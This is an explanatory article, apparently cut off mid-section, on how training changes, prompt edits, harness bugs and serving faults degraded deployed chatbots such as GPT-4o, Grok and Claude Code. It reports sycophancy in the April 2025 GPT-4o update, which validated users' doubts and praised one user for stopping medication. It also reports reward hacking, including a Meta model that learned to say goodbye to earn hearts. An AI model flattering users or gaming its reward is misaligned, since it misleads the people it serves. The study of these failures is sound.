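# Model behavior failures introduced by updates, bugs and prompt changes

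## What can developers change in a deployed model, and how does a change go wrong?

After releasing an AI model, companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, retrain it, rewrite the instructions that accompany each user's message, and alter the software and hardware that produce its answers. Many of these changes improve the product or make no visible difference, but some have made chatbots flatter their users, praise Hitler, lose track of their own work or produce corrupted text. Engineers call a change a regression when it makes the system worse at something it previously did acceptably.

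The best-documented regressions date from 2025 and 2026 and concern large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such a model is a chain of parts with different people in charge of each, though it looks like a single program to the user. Any part can fail while the rest work normally.

### One request, layer by layer

A request to a chatbot may first go through a router, software that decides which model or server handles it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes how this works in GPT-5, released in August 2025. A fast model answers most questions, a slower reasoning model handles hard ones, and a router picks between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools the task needs, and cues such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit, so someone who asks for feedback on the same cover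 letter twice might get a strong model at noon and a weaker one at three o'clock. OpenAI's engineers control the router, but its behavior can also change without a new decision from them, because OpenAI trains it continuously on signals such as how often users switch models by hand. Engineers can reverse a routing rule about as fast as any other piece of software, but to reverse what the router has learned, they need a saved copy of its earlier state.

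Developers can also change the system prompt, a set of plain-language instructions placed before the user's messages that covers things like tone, length or what to refuse. A business that builds its own product on a model usually writes its own. The system prompt is the quickest part to change, since one edit can reach every later conversation and deleting the edit undoes it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt on a Sunday night in April 2025 to make a version of GPT-4o less flattering. On Monday it began returning to the earlier model, a process that took about 24 hours. It can be hard to know which line of a prompt to delete, so engineers use ablation, which means removing lines and measuring how the answers change.

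The harness, the software around the model, manages the system prompt along with the model's other instructions, memory, tools and settings. In a plain chat it may do little more than resend the conversation with each new message, but it does more in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so that the model has a record of why it made its edits, and sends an effort setting that controls how long the model thinks. Product engineers change all this through ordinary software releases and undo changes the same way. Users can override some settings, but few do. When Anthropic lowered the default effort in March 2026, most users kept the default even after the company added notices about it.

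A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns input into output. The developer can alter them, and if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download it, so can each company that hosts a copy. A host can also quantize the weights, storing each number less precisely to save money. Retraining is slow, and nobody can delete a trait from the weights the way they can delete a sentence from a prompt. But a developer that has kept the old weights can restore them. This is a rollback, a term for returning to any earlier version or setting, including those of prompts and code.

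The weights do not yield a sentence. They yield a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one, and the software then draws one token at random, with the odds depending on the scores. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula. If zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

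P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the first about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and 62% of the time at 2. The model's weights are the same in all three cases. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure until the reply ends. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on auditing companies that sell access to models, lists other adjustments that honest providers make without documenting them, including cutting off unlikely tokens and penalizing repetition.

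All this happens on the serving stack, the hardware and software that run a trained model and return its output to users. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and each platform needs its own optimizations. Infrastructure engineers adjust the stack for speed or cost, often without intending to affect the answers. They can quickly correct a wrong setting once they find it. A fault in a compiler, the program that translates the model's code into instructions for a chip, can be harder to deal with. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one such fault had lain dormant before it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

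A filter may screen the finished text before the user reads it, and filters have regressions too. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analyzed serious incidents from Microsoft's records in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* and found that a malfunctioning filter was the main symptom in 3.8% of them. Some of these filters let harmful output through and others blocked legitimate requests.

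### How a developer makes and checks an update

When engineers change a model's weights, they do not write the resulting behavior down anywhere; it comes from training. A model first learns from a large body of text. Post-training then shapes how it answers and behaves. OpenAI says its post-training begins by having the model imitate good responses written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each one counts affects the model's responses. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Each involved new post-training and often merged many small adjustments that staff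 had tested separately.

Developers don't directly specify how an update will change a model's behavior, so they have to measure the result. In 2025, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are sets of test tasks that involve no live users, and asked experienced staff to talk to each candidate model and report how it felt. Some of its safety tests were evaluation gates, which an update must pass before release. These gates dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while OpenAI measured hallucination and deception mainly to track its overall progress. A candidate that passed went into an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users receive different versions and the developer compares their ratings and habits. A developer can then use a staged rollout, releasing the update to a growing share of users with a chance to stop at each step.

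Detection lag is the time from a fault's release until the developer recognizes it. The time until repair is measured separately, and the two can differ considerably. OpenAI took about three days to recognize the problem with the flattering version of GPT-4o and roughly two more to finish removing it.

Business customers can protect themselves against changes by choosing a pinned version, a dated model version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", that they can keep using when newer ones appear. The date implies that the model will stay consistent, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that customers have had no practical way to verify this. A provider might keep the weights and still change the inference software or the chips the model runs on.

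### Three kinds of failure

Sometimes engineers make exactly the change they planned but misjudge its effect, as happened with the GPT-4o update. It happened again in April 2026, when Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make replies shorter. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, and only a broader set of evaluations, run after complaints, showed a 3% drop on one test. The lower effort setting is only a partial example, because Anthropic's own tests had already shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. The company foresaw the loss but misjudged how much its users would mind.

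With a software bug, the code does something that nobody planned. For example, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once from any Claude Code session that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn.

Someone with access can also alter the system without authorization. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave this explanation for political statements by its chatbot Grok in both February and May 2025, The Decoder (2025) reported. The May edit bypassed a review process that xAI already had for prompt changes, according to Neowin (2025).

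Each kind calls for a different remedy. Broader evaluations might catch a planned change with a bad effect, and code review and software tests are meant to find bugs, but none of these helps much against a person who can bypass them. The kinds can also overlap. In July 2025 an update to Grok's surrounding code brought back deprecated instructions, according to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Their return was a bug, but the lines that xAI blamed, which Willison (2025) reproduces, included one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", which somebody had presumably written on purpose.

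The table classifies the main incidents by the developers' own explanations, except for GPT-5. That entry is based on the complaint that the new router caused the poor launch (Fortune, 2025).

| Incident | Layer | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | Unauthorized change |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights, through post-training | Intended change, unforeseen effect |
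| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Unauthorized change |
| Grok, July 2025 | Harness code that supplied old instructions | Software bug |
| GPT-5 launch, August 2025 | Router | Intended change, unforeseen effect |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Router (one bug) and serving stack (two bugs) | Software bugs |
| Claude Code, March 2026: lower default effort | Harness | Intended change, misjudged trade-off |
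| Claude Code, March 2026: lost reasoning | Harness | Software bug |
| Claude Code, April 2026: shorter replies | System prompt | Intended change, unforeseen effect |

### Why the symptom does not identify the layer

If the advice on the cover letter comes back short and careless, several different changes could have produced much the same reply. The router may have picked a weaker model, someone may have added a length limit to the system prompt or lowered the effort setting, or the host may have quantized the weights too far.

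Chen and colleagues found this pattern throughout Microsoft's records for June 2020 to February 2024. They traced serious incidents to infrastructure (27.2%), configuration (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), misuse by customers (14.1%) and operators' errors (12.7%), but the same symptom could have different causes. Gibberish, for example, sometimes came from a faulty graphics chip. Most of the incidents were slowdowns or failed deployments, and bad output was the main symptom in only 14.5%. The breakdown of causes therefore doesn't reliably show how often each one produces bad output, but bad output can still be hard to trace to its cause.

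A successful fix is weak evidence of where a fault began, because engineers often fix a problem by changing a different part of the system. They fixed only 7.6% of the Microsoft incidents by changing code, although code bugs had caused a far larger share, because a rollback or an improvised workaround is faster. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of another set of serious incidents, also found that most ended through operational steps or automatic recovery. OpenAI's Sunday-night edit was a workaround too, since it changed the prompt to limit the effects of a fault in the weights.

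Overlapping faults make diagnosis even harder. The three Claude Code changes reached different groups of users on different dates, and Anthropic writes that together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Small regressions are also hard to detect because some variation in a model's output is normal. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and saw the next-token probabilities fluctuate around an average. Servers process requests in batches, and both the other requests in a batch and the chip used can slightly affect the arithmetic.

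This is also why a developer can truthfully say that the model has not changed while its answers get worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats a model as unchanged if its weights are the same. Chauvin and colleagues compare outputs instead, and treat two services as equivalent only if their responses to every prompt follow the same probabilities. A new system prompt leaves the weights the same but usually changes those probabilities. xAI was referring to the model in the first sense when it called the cause of Grok's July 2025 posts "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), but the second sense is the one that matters to people reading those posts. Anthropic's assurance that it never intentionally degrades its models is about motive, so it is compatible with every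 bug in the table.

### Who supplies the evidence

Nearly everything public about the causes of these failures comes from the companies responsible, usually in a postmortem, a developer's written account of a failure, its causes and its repair. Only the developer has the logs, the code and the old weights. Outsiders can confirm what Grok posted, but they can't check xAI's claim that an employee acted without permission, and xAI did not disclose who it was. Companies also have a reason to prefer blaming a bug or a rogue employee, since either is less embarrassing than a bad decision. Some accounts deserve more trust because they make the company look bad. OpenAI, for example, admitted that it had launched the GPT-4o update after expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Early accounts can also be incomplete. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident notice for Claude,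 described two bugs on September 9, and the company's postmortem later that month described three.

The larger gap is the failures that no one wrote up. Anthropic wrote in its postmortem, "We don't typically share this level of technical detail about our infrastructure" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). Microsoft let researchers study its incident records but had them withhold the true counts.

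The best outside evidence of changes to deployed models comes from Chauvin and colleagues. For more than four months in 2025, they sent hourly one-letter requests to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, and looked for lasting shifts in the probabilities of the first token. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They could date the changes to within about a day but could not find out what any of them had been. When they asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and the hosting company Fireworks did not reply. Two other hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. A shift in probabilities need not be a failure, and the method cannot distinguish a new chip from a retrained model. It also works only where a provider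 returns token probabilities. These were available from 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services.

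## Why did the April 2025 GPT-4o update flatter users, and how did it pass review?

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is unusually well documented. The company published two explanations within about a week of the release, and employees later told reporters how it had chosen that version over others. Researchers call the update's fault sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them even when they are wrong.

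### What users saw

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. Over the weekend, people posted screenshots of the chatbot praising almost anything they typed. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (VentureBeat, 2025). Late that night, engineers edited the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday they began the day-long rollback. Free users got the previous version back before paying users did (Gerken, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*).

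OpenAI later wrote that the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Users posted examples of each. One Reddit user said ChatGPT kept telling a friend with relationship problems that the friend's negative thoughts were correct and that the couple should break up. Another user claimed that the chatbot had praised them for getting angry at someone who asked for directions. A second VentureBeat (2025) article recounts that it called a joke plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. When a user reported stopping their medication and starting a spiritual awakening, ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey", according to CNN (2025).

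These are screenshots and secondhand stories, and some came from people trying to provoke a silly answer. One user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster, and ChatGPT replied that the choice was not "wrong", only "revealing". OpenAI declined to comment on the medication reply and gave no figure for how often the model answered this way. But it confirmed the general pattern, and a reply to a made-up message still indicates what a sincere user might have received.

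### OpenAI's explanation of the cause

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory (what ChatGPT stores about a user from earlier conversations), and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

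OpenAI called this an "early assessment". It did not say what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had, and it did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data.

An invented example shows how such a shift could work. Suppose a user asks for feedback on a weak cover letter, and training compares two answers. The honest answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the total reward is a weighted average, with 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user approval, the honest answer gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

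| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The two answers and their scores on each signal stay the same. The middle row shows how changes can look safe one at a time. If two adjustments each move 0.15 of the weight from the primary signal to approval, the honest answer still wins after either one alone but loses after both.

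Training does not simply pick the winner, however. Developers usually include a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes a model for moving away from a reference model, typically the one they started from. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard formula for the ideal result of such training:

P_new(y) = P_old(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

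Here P_old(y) is the probability of answer y before training, r(y) is its reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures optimization pressure, and a weaker KL penalty means a larger β. Suppose the two cover-letter answers start out equally likely and β is 10. With the first row's weights, the probability of flattery falls from 50% to about 17%. With the last row's weights, it rises to 69%, and at a β of 50 it would reach 98%. A small difference in reward can therefore produce a large change in behavior if the optimization pressure is high enough.

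Shapira and colleagues prove that when training optimizes weakly for reward, sycophancy grows if answers that endorse a user's false belief earn more reward on average than answers that correct it. Under strong optimization, the average no longer reliably predicts the change, because a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh many with low rewards. The effect nearly vanishes when the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer. In their experiments, rewards often favored agreement, and the difference in reward predicted whether sycophancy rose or fell.

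A typical reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up rates a single answer, so OpenAI seems to have trained a separate model to predict the ratings. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) suspects that this model was too easy to exploit, since reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever reward is easiest to raise. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but its staff similarly concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

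The system prompt may have contributed too. After the Sunday-night fix, OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator extracted the prompts from before and after the fix, and Willison (2025) published a comparison. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", as quoted by Goldman (2025) in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. In its May 2 account, OpenAI mentions the prompt only as part of the repair. The company went on to replace the whole model, so it evidently did not think the prompt was the main problem.

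### Does training on approval make a model sycophantic?

The closest public test of the thumbs-up explanation comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user would react to an answer with "Love", a heart emoji in the Meta AI chatbot. They then trained three versions of a Llama model on a mixture of rewards. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three, while predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Adding hearts at the highest weight reduced helpfulness's share of the total from 70% to 54%.

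The researchers randomly assigned real users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the high one, though the 28% rise was small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 prompts to 128. In offline tests, the helpfulness score dropped by 4% and 16% respectively. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

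The high-weight version also showed reward hacking, earning reward through a shortcut that does not serve the developer's purpose. Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some chats every reply included it. Testers at OpenAI reported nearly the opposite problem with the April update, which they said pushed too hard to keep people talking. The unwanted behavior a model learns from this kind of feedback seems to depend on when and why users give it.

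The study by Han and colleagues supports OpenAI's claim that a modest weight on approval can change a model's manner and make it less helpful. They did not measure whether their model agreed with false claims. OpenAI's other claim, that people reward agreement even when it is wrong, needs evidence about what people prefer.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets of human judgments about chatbot answers. For each, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points for HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves; 8.6 for Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own prompts; and 1.5 for Community Alignment, which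 sampled annotators in five countries. People usually preferred agreement where it was justified, for instance when the user was right about a fact.

When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. The Arena result matters for ChatGPT because users who click thumbs-up are in much the same position as Arena voters. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. The Arena figure fits Schulman's view, although the two collections also differ in annotators, topics and instructions.

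Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran a training experiment, using an AI judge instead of users. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. Then they trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps with grading instructions that either emphasized or suppressed selected values. Emphasizing the values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with suppressing them. With randomly chosen values, inappropriate agreement rose in some cases and fell in others. An effect of that size would not by itself turn a balanced assistant into the April version of GPT-4o.

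Two other studies challenge the idea that sycophancy comes from training for approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Models trained only to imitate good responses already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

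Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* and found more mixed results. Before any post-training, the models already shifted toward an answer that someone suggested in the prompt, and shifted more when that person was described as a professor than as an unreliable source. They mostly kept their answers when a user merely objected, but every post-trained version gave in more often. Yang and colleagues found that models often gave in to objections even before post-training. Both teams tested Llama 3.1 at that stage, so the disagreement probably comes from their methods. Yang and colleagues wrote up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, while Yao and colleagues sent a single plain objection to a multiple-choice answer.

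Both results are compatible with OpenAI's explanation. GPT-4o had completed every stage of training long before April 2025, and OpenAI was explaining why an existing tendency suddenly grew. The open models also learned from curated comparisons, which may reward flattery less than ChatGPT's thumbs ratings do. But because the averages are modest, the thumbs data alone seems an incomplete explanation, and OpenAI blamed a combination of factors.

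Memory was one part of that combination. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a broad effect in tests of 14 other models. Placing a profile of the user directly before a question written for that user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, without any retraining.

### How the update passed review

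OpenAI trained many candidate versions of GPT-4o for the April release, each in a slightly different way, and ran four kinds of checks on them.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
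| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users liked it |
| Expert testing | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and in line with OpenAI's guidelines | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

None of these checks included a release test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as models mirroring their users and users relying on them emotionally, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI employees were already developing sycophancy tests, and that Anthropic had built one in 2022. The safety evaluations focused on malicious users, so they were unlikely to protect a lonely or overconfident person asking for advice. OpenAI admitted that it had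 not paid enough attention to how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

The A/B test counted thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn, so a good result showed that the training had worked but was not independent evidence that the answers were better. Meta's study shows how closely a training signal can track live test results. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, scores from the heart-predicting model had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues recommended using such scores to screen new releases, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

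One candidate, known inside the company as HH, stood out in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees told the Times. Then Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried it and said it felt off. It praised users extravagantly and pushed to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

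OpenAI gave a milder account, writing that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team raised the problem on Slack but not in a formal test report. But if the Times's sequence is correct, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its account suggests.

OpenAI says it launched HH because of positive signals from users, and that this was "the wrong call". Lambert thinks most AI researchers would also have been tempted to launch it. A lab may have hundreds of scores for a new model, nearly all favorable, and it seems risky to hold back a release because a few colleagues have a bad feeling about it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to trust the numbers, because by April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure for the ChatGPT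 product team.

Some people in the field believe OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose and backed down only when users complained. Lambert disagrees, saying that the people who train model behavior at the leading labs are not thinking about user retention. That may be true of the trainers, but the Times found that daily use helped HH stand out from the other candidate versions. A company that keeps choosing the version people come back to can end up with a flattering model without anyone intending it.

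### Two explanations, three days apart

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It did not mention the review or the testers' doubts. It described learning from thumbs ratings as a normal part of training its models, whereas in its May 2 account it identified an additional reward signal that this update had introduced. Willison called the first post "relatively thin".

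Willison was delighted with the second account, which he compared to a good postmortem of a service outage. He was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never trained on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data this way before, even though it had collected the data for a couple of years. He thought the company's biggest mistake was giving test results and metrics more weight than the experts' judgment. Lambert also praised the account but argued that OpenAI had made its training more complicated faster than it had improved its tests.

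Other critics doubted that better tests would be enough. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, argued before either explanation came out that sycophancy is "the inevitable result" of using A/B tests to shape a model's personality. OpenAI promised to let behavioral problems block future launches, but it planned to improve its A/B tests and did not promise to stop using ratings as a reward. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that training a model not to flatter might only teach it not to flatter "when it'll be obvious".

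The previous version of GPT-4o, called GG inside OpenAI, also flattered users, though less severely. OpenAI described it as more balanced, and it probably was compared with HH. But GG dated only from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the "last couple of" updates that Altman had called sycophantic. An older model might have flattered people less, but GG was better at math, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

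## How can errors in training change what a model learns to do?

OpenAI said its GPT-4o update went wrong because of how it had combined reward signals. Training can also go wrong because the software computes a different reward from the one its programmers intended, or because a reward favors something nobody noticed. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely whatever the score measures, so a small scoring mistake can have a large effect on behavior.

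### The reversed sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes a clear case from a 2019 research experiment at OpenAI that was never part of a product. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. Workers hired through Scale AI read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 write continuations that the reward model scored highly. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model whose continuations labelers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time.

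During this work, someone reorganized the code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored what the labelers disliked. The labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, even if it was cheerful. The researchers wrote that rule to keep explicit text out, but the reversed reward favored such text because it most reliably earned low scores. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage.

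The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which workers pull to halt an assembly line, could have prevented it by letting any labeler stop the training. In some of their experiments, labelers rated new outputs while the model trained, so a labeler could have seen the explicit text hours before a researcher did.

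OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a shorter account of the same work, calls the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The reason lies in the KL penalty. The model's training objective was

R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a continuation, and π and ρ are the probabilities that the model in training and the original model give to it. If training has made a continuation more likely, π/ρ is greater than 1, its logarithm is positive, and the penalty lowers the total, R. β sets the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.5, a continuation that has become ten times as likely loses about 1.15 points. The average of log(π/ρ) over the model's own outputs is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

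The penalty keeps the model's text readable. A reward model learns from ordinary sentences, and its scores for strings unlike them are unreliable. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty and rewarded GPT-2 for positive sentiment alone, it wrote text such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

Their description of the bug contains an apparent puzzle. They write that it reversed the sign of the reward and also the sign of the KL penalty. Applied to the formula above, that would give −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the model for writing what the original model found improbable. The result should have been gibberish. The likely explanation is that the two reversals overlapped, though this is an inference from the formula and the paper does not spell it out. If the first reversal negated the whole of R, including the penalty, and the second negated the penalty again, the penalty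 would have ended up with its proper sign:

−r − β log(π / ρ)

This reading also fits the researchers' remark that reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much depends on the sign of the penalty. Suppose a model can write one of three continuations, which are neutral, pleasant and bad. The original model writes them with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, their rewards are 0, 1 and −2, and β is 0.5. The policy (the set of output probabilities) that gives the highest average R comes from the formula that Shapira and colleagues used, except that β is now the strength of the penalty and so divides the reward:

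π(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* why this policy is the best one. Apart from a constant, the average R depends only on the KL divergence between the model's current policy and the best one, so it is highest when the two are identical.

Training with the correct objective multiplies the probability of the pleasant continuation by e², or about 7.4, and that of the bad one by e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. The three products are 0.70, 1.85 and 0.0009. Dividing by their total gives the bad continuation a probability of about 0.04%. If r alone changes sign, the bad continuation's multiplier becomes e⁴, or about 55, and its probability rises to 79%.

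If the penalty changes sign too, the formula no longer applies. The model is now rewarded for moving away from the original, and it gets the highest total by putting all its probability on a single output, which gives −r − β log ρ. For the bad continuation, this is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. Suppose the model can also produce a string of gibberish that has a reward of 0 and that the original model would write once in a billion tries. The total for that string is 0.5 × 20.7, or about 10.4, which is much higher than the total for the bad continuation.

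| Output | Original probability | Reward | Best policy, correct objective | Best policy, only r reversed | Total, r and penalty both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.70 | 0 | 27% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Pleasant | 0.25 | 1 | 72% | 1% | −0.3 |
| Bad | 0.05 | −2 | 0.04% | 79% | 3.5 |
| Gibberish | 0.000000001 | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 10.4 |

In the 2019 run, the penalty probably worked as designed, and it made the failure worse. A model that fluently writes whatever people rated lowest can do more harm than one that produces gibberish.

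### A penalty with no effect

Programmers can also write a KL penalty that has the right sign but has no effect. Tang and Munos, working at Meta, found this mistake and related ones in published papers and open-source code. They say the errors may affect TRL and Open Instruct, two projects that many researchers use to train language models.

The mistake concerns the gradient, which tells the software in which direction to adjust each weight. To get the penalty's gradient, programmers often estimate the KL divergence from a sample of the model's outputs and have the software differentiate that estimate. But changing the weights also changes which outputs the model is likely to produce, and differentiating the estimate leaves this out. With the simplest estimate, log(π/ρ), the part that remains averages to exactly zero:

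Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, however the weights change. So the code includes the penalty and computes a sensible-looking value for it, but on average the penalty does not pull the model back. Tang and Munos tried this version on a small artificial problem where the penalty should have drawn the policy toward a reference. The policy drifted further away instead, probably because the updates were only random noise.

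A more popular estimate does restrain the model, but only because an extra term that programmers added to make the estimate less noisy happens to have that effect. When Tang and Munos combined this estimate with a reward, training settled on a different policy from the one in the formula above.

They did not try to show how much the penalty matters for language models, and a model can turn out well without one. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) adds some evidence from language models. Versions of the penalty with incorrect gradients sometimes made training unstable, while versions with correct gradients gave better results on both the kinds of task used in training and other kinds.

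TRL has had at least one other error of this sort. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), one faulty line in TRL's code for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, replaced a correction meant for each token with an average over the whole response. This made the gradients wrong, but the training loss, which engineers watch to see whether a model is learning, fell as usual.

### The goblins

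A reward can teach a model something odd even when software computes it exactly as written. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several models in the GPT-5 series picked up a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1, although the habit may have started earlier. Users were complaining that ChatGPT had become strangely overfamiliar, so staff began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not look especially alarming at the time.

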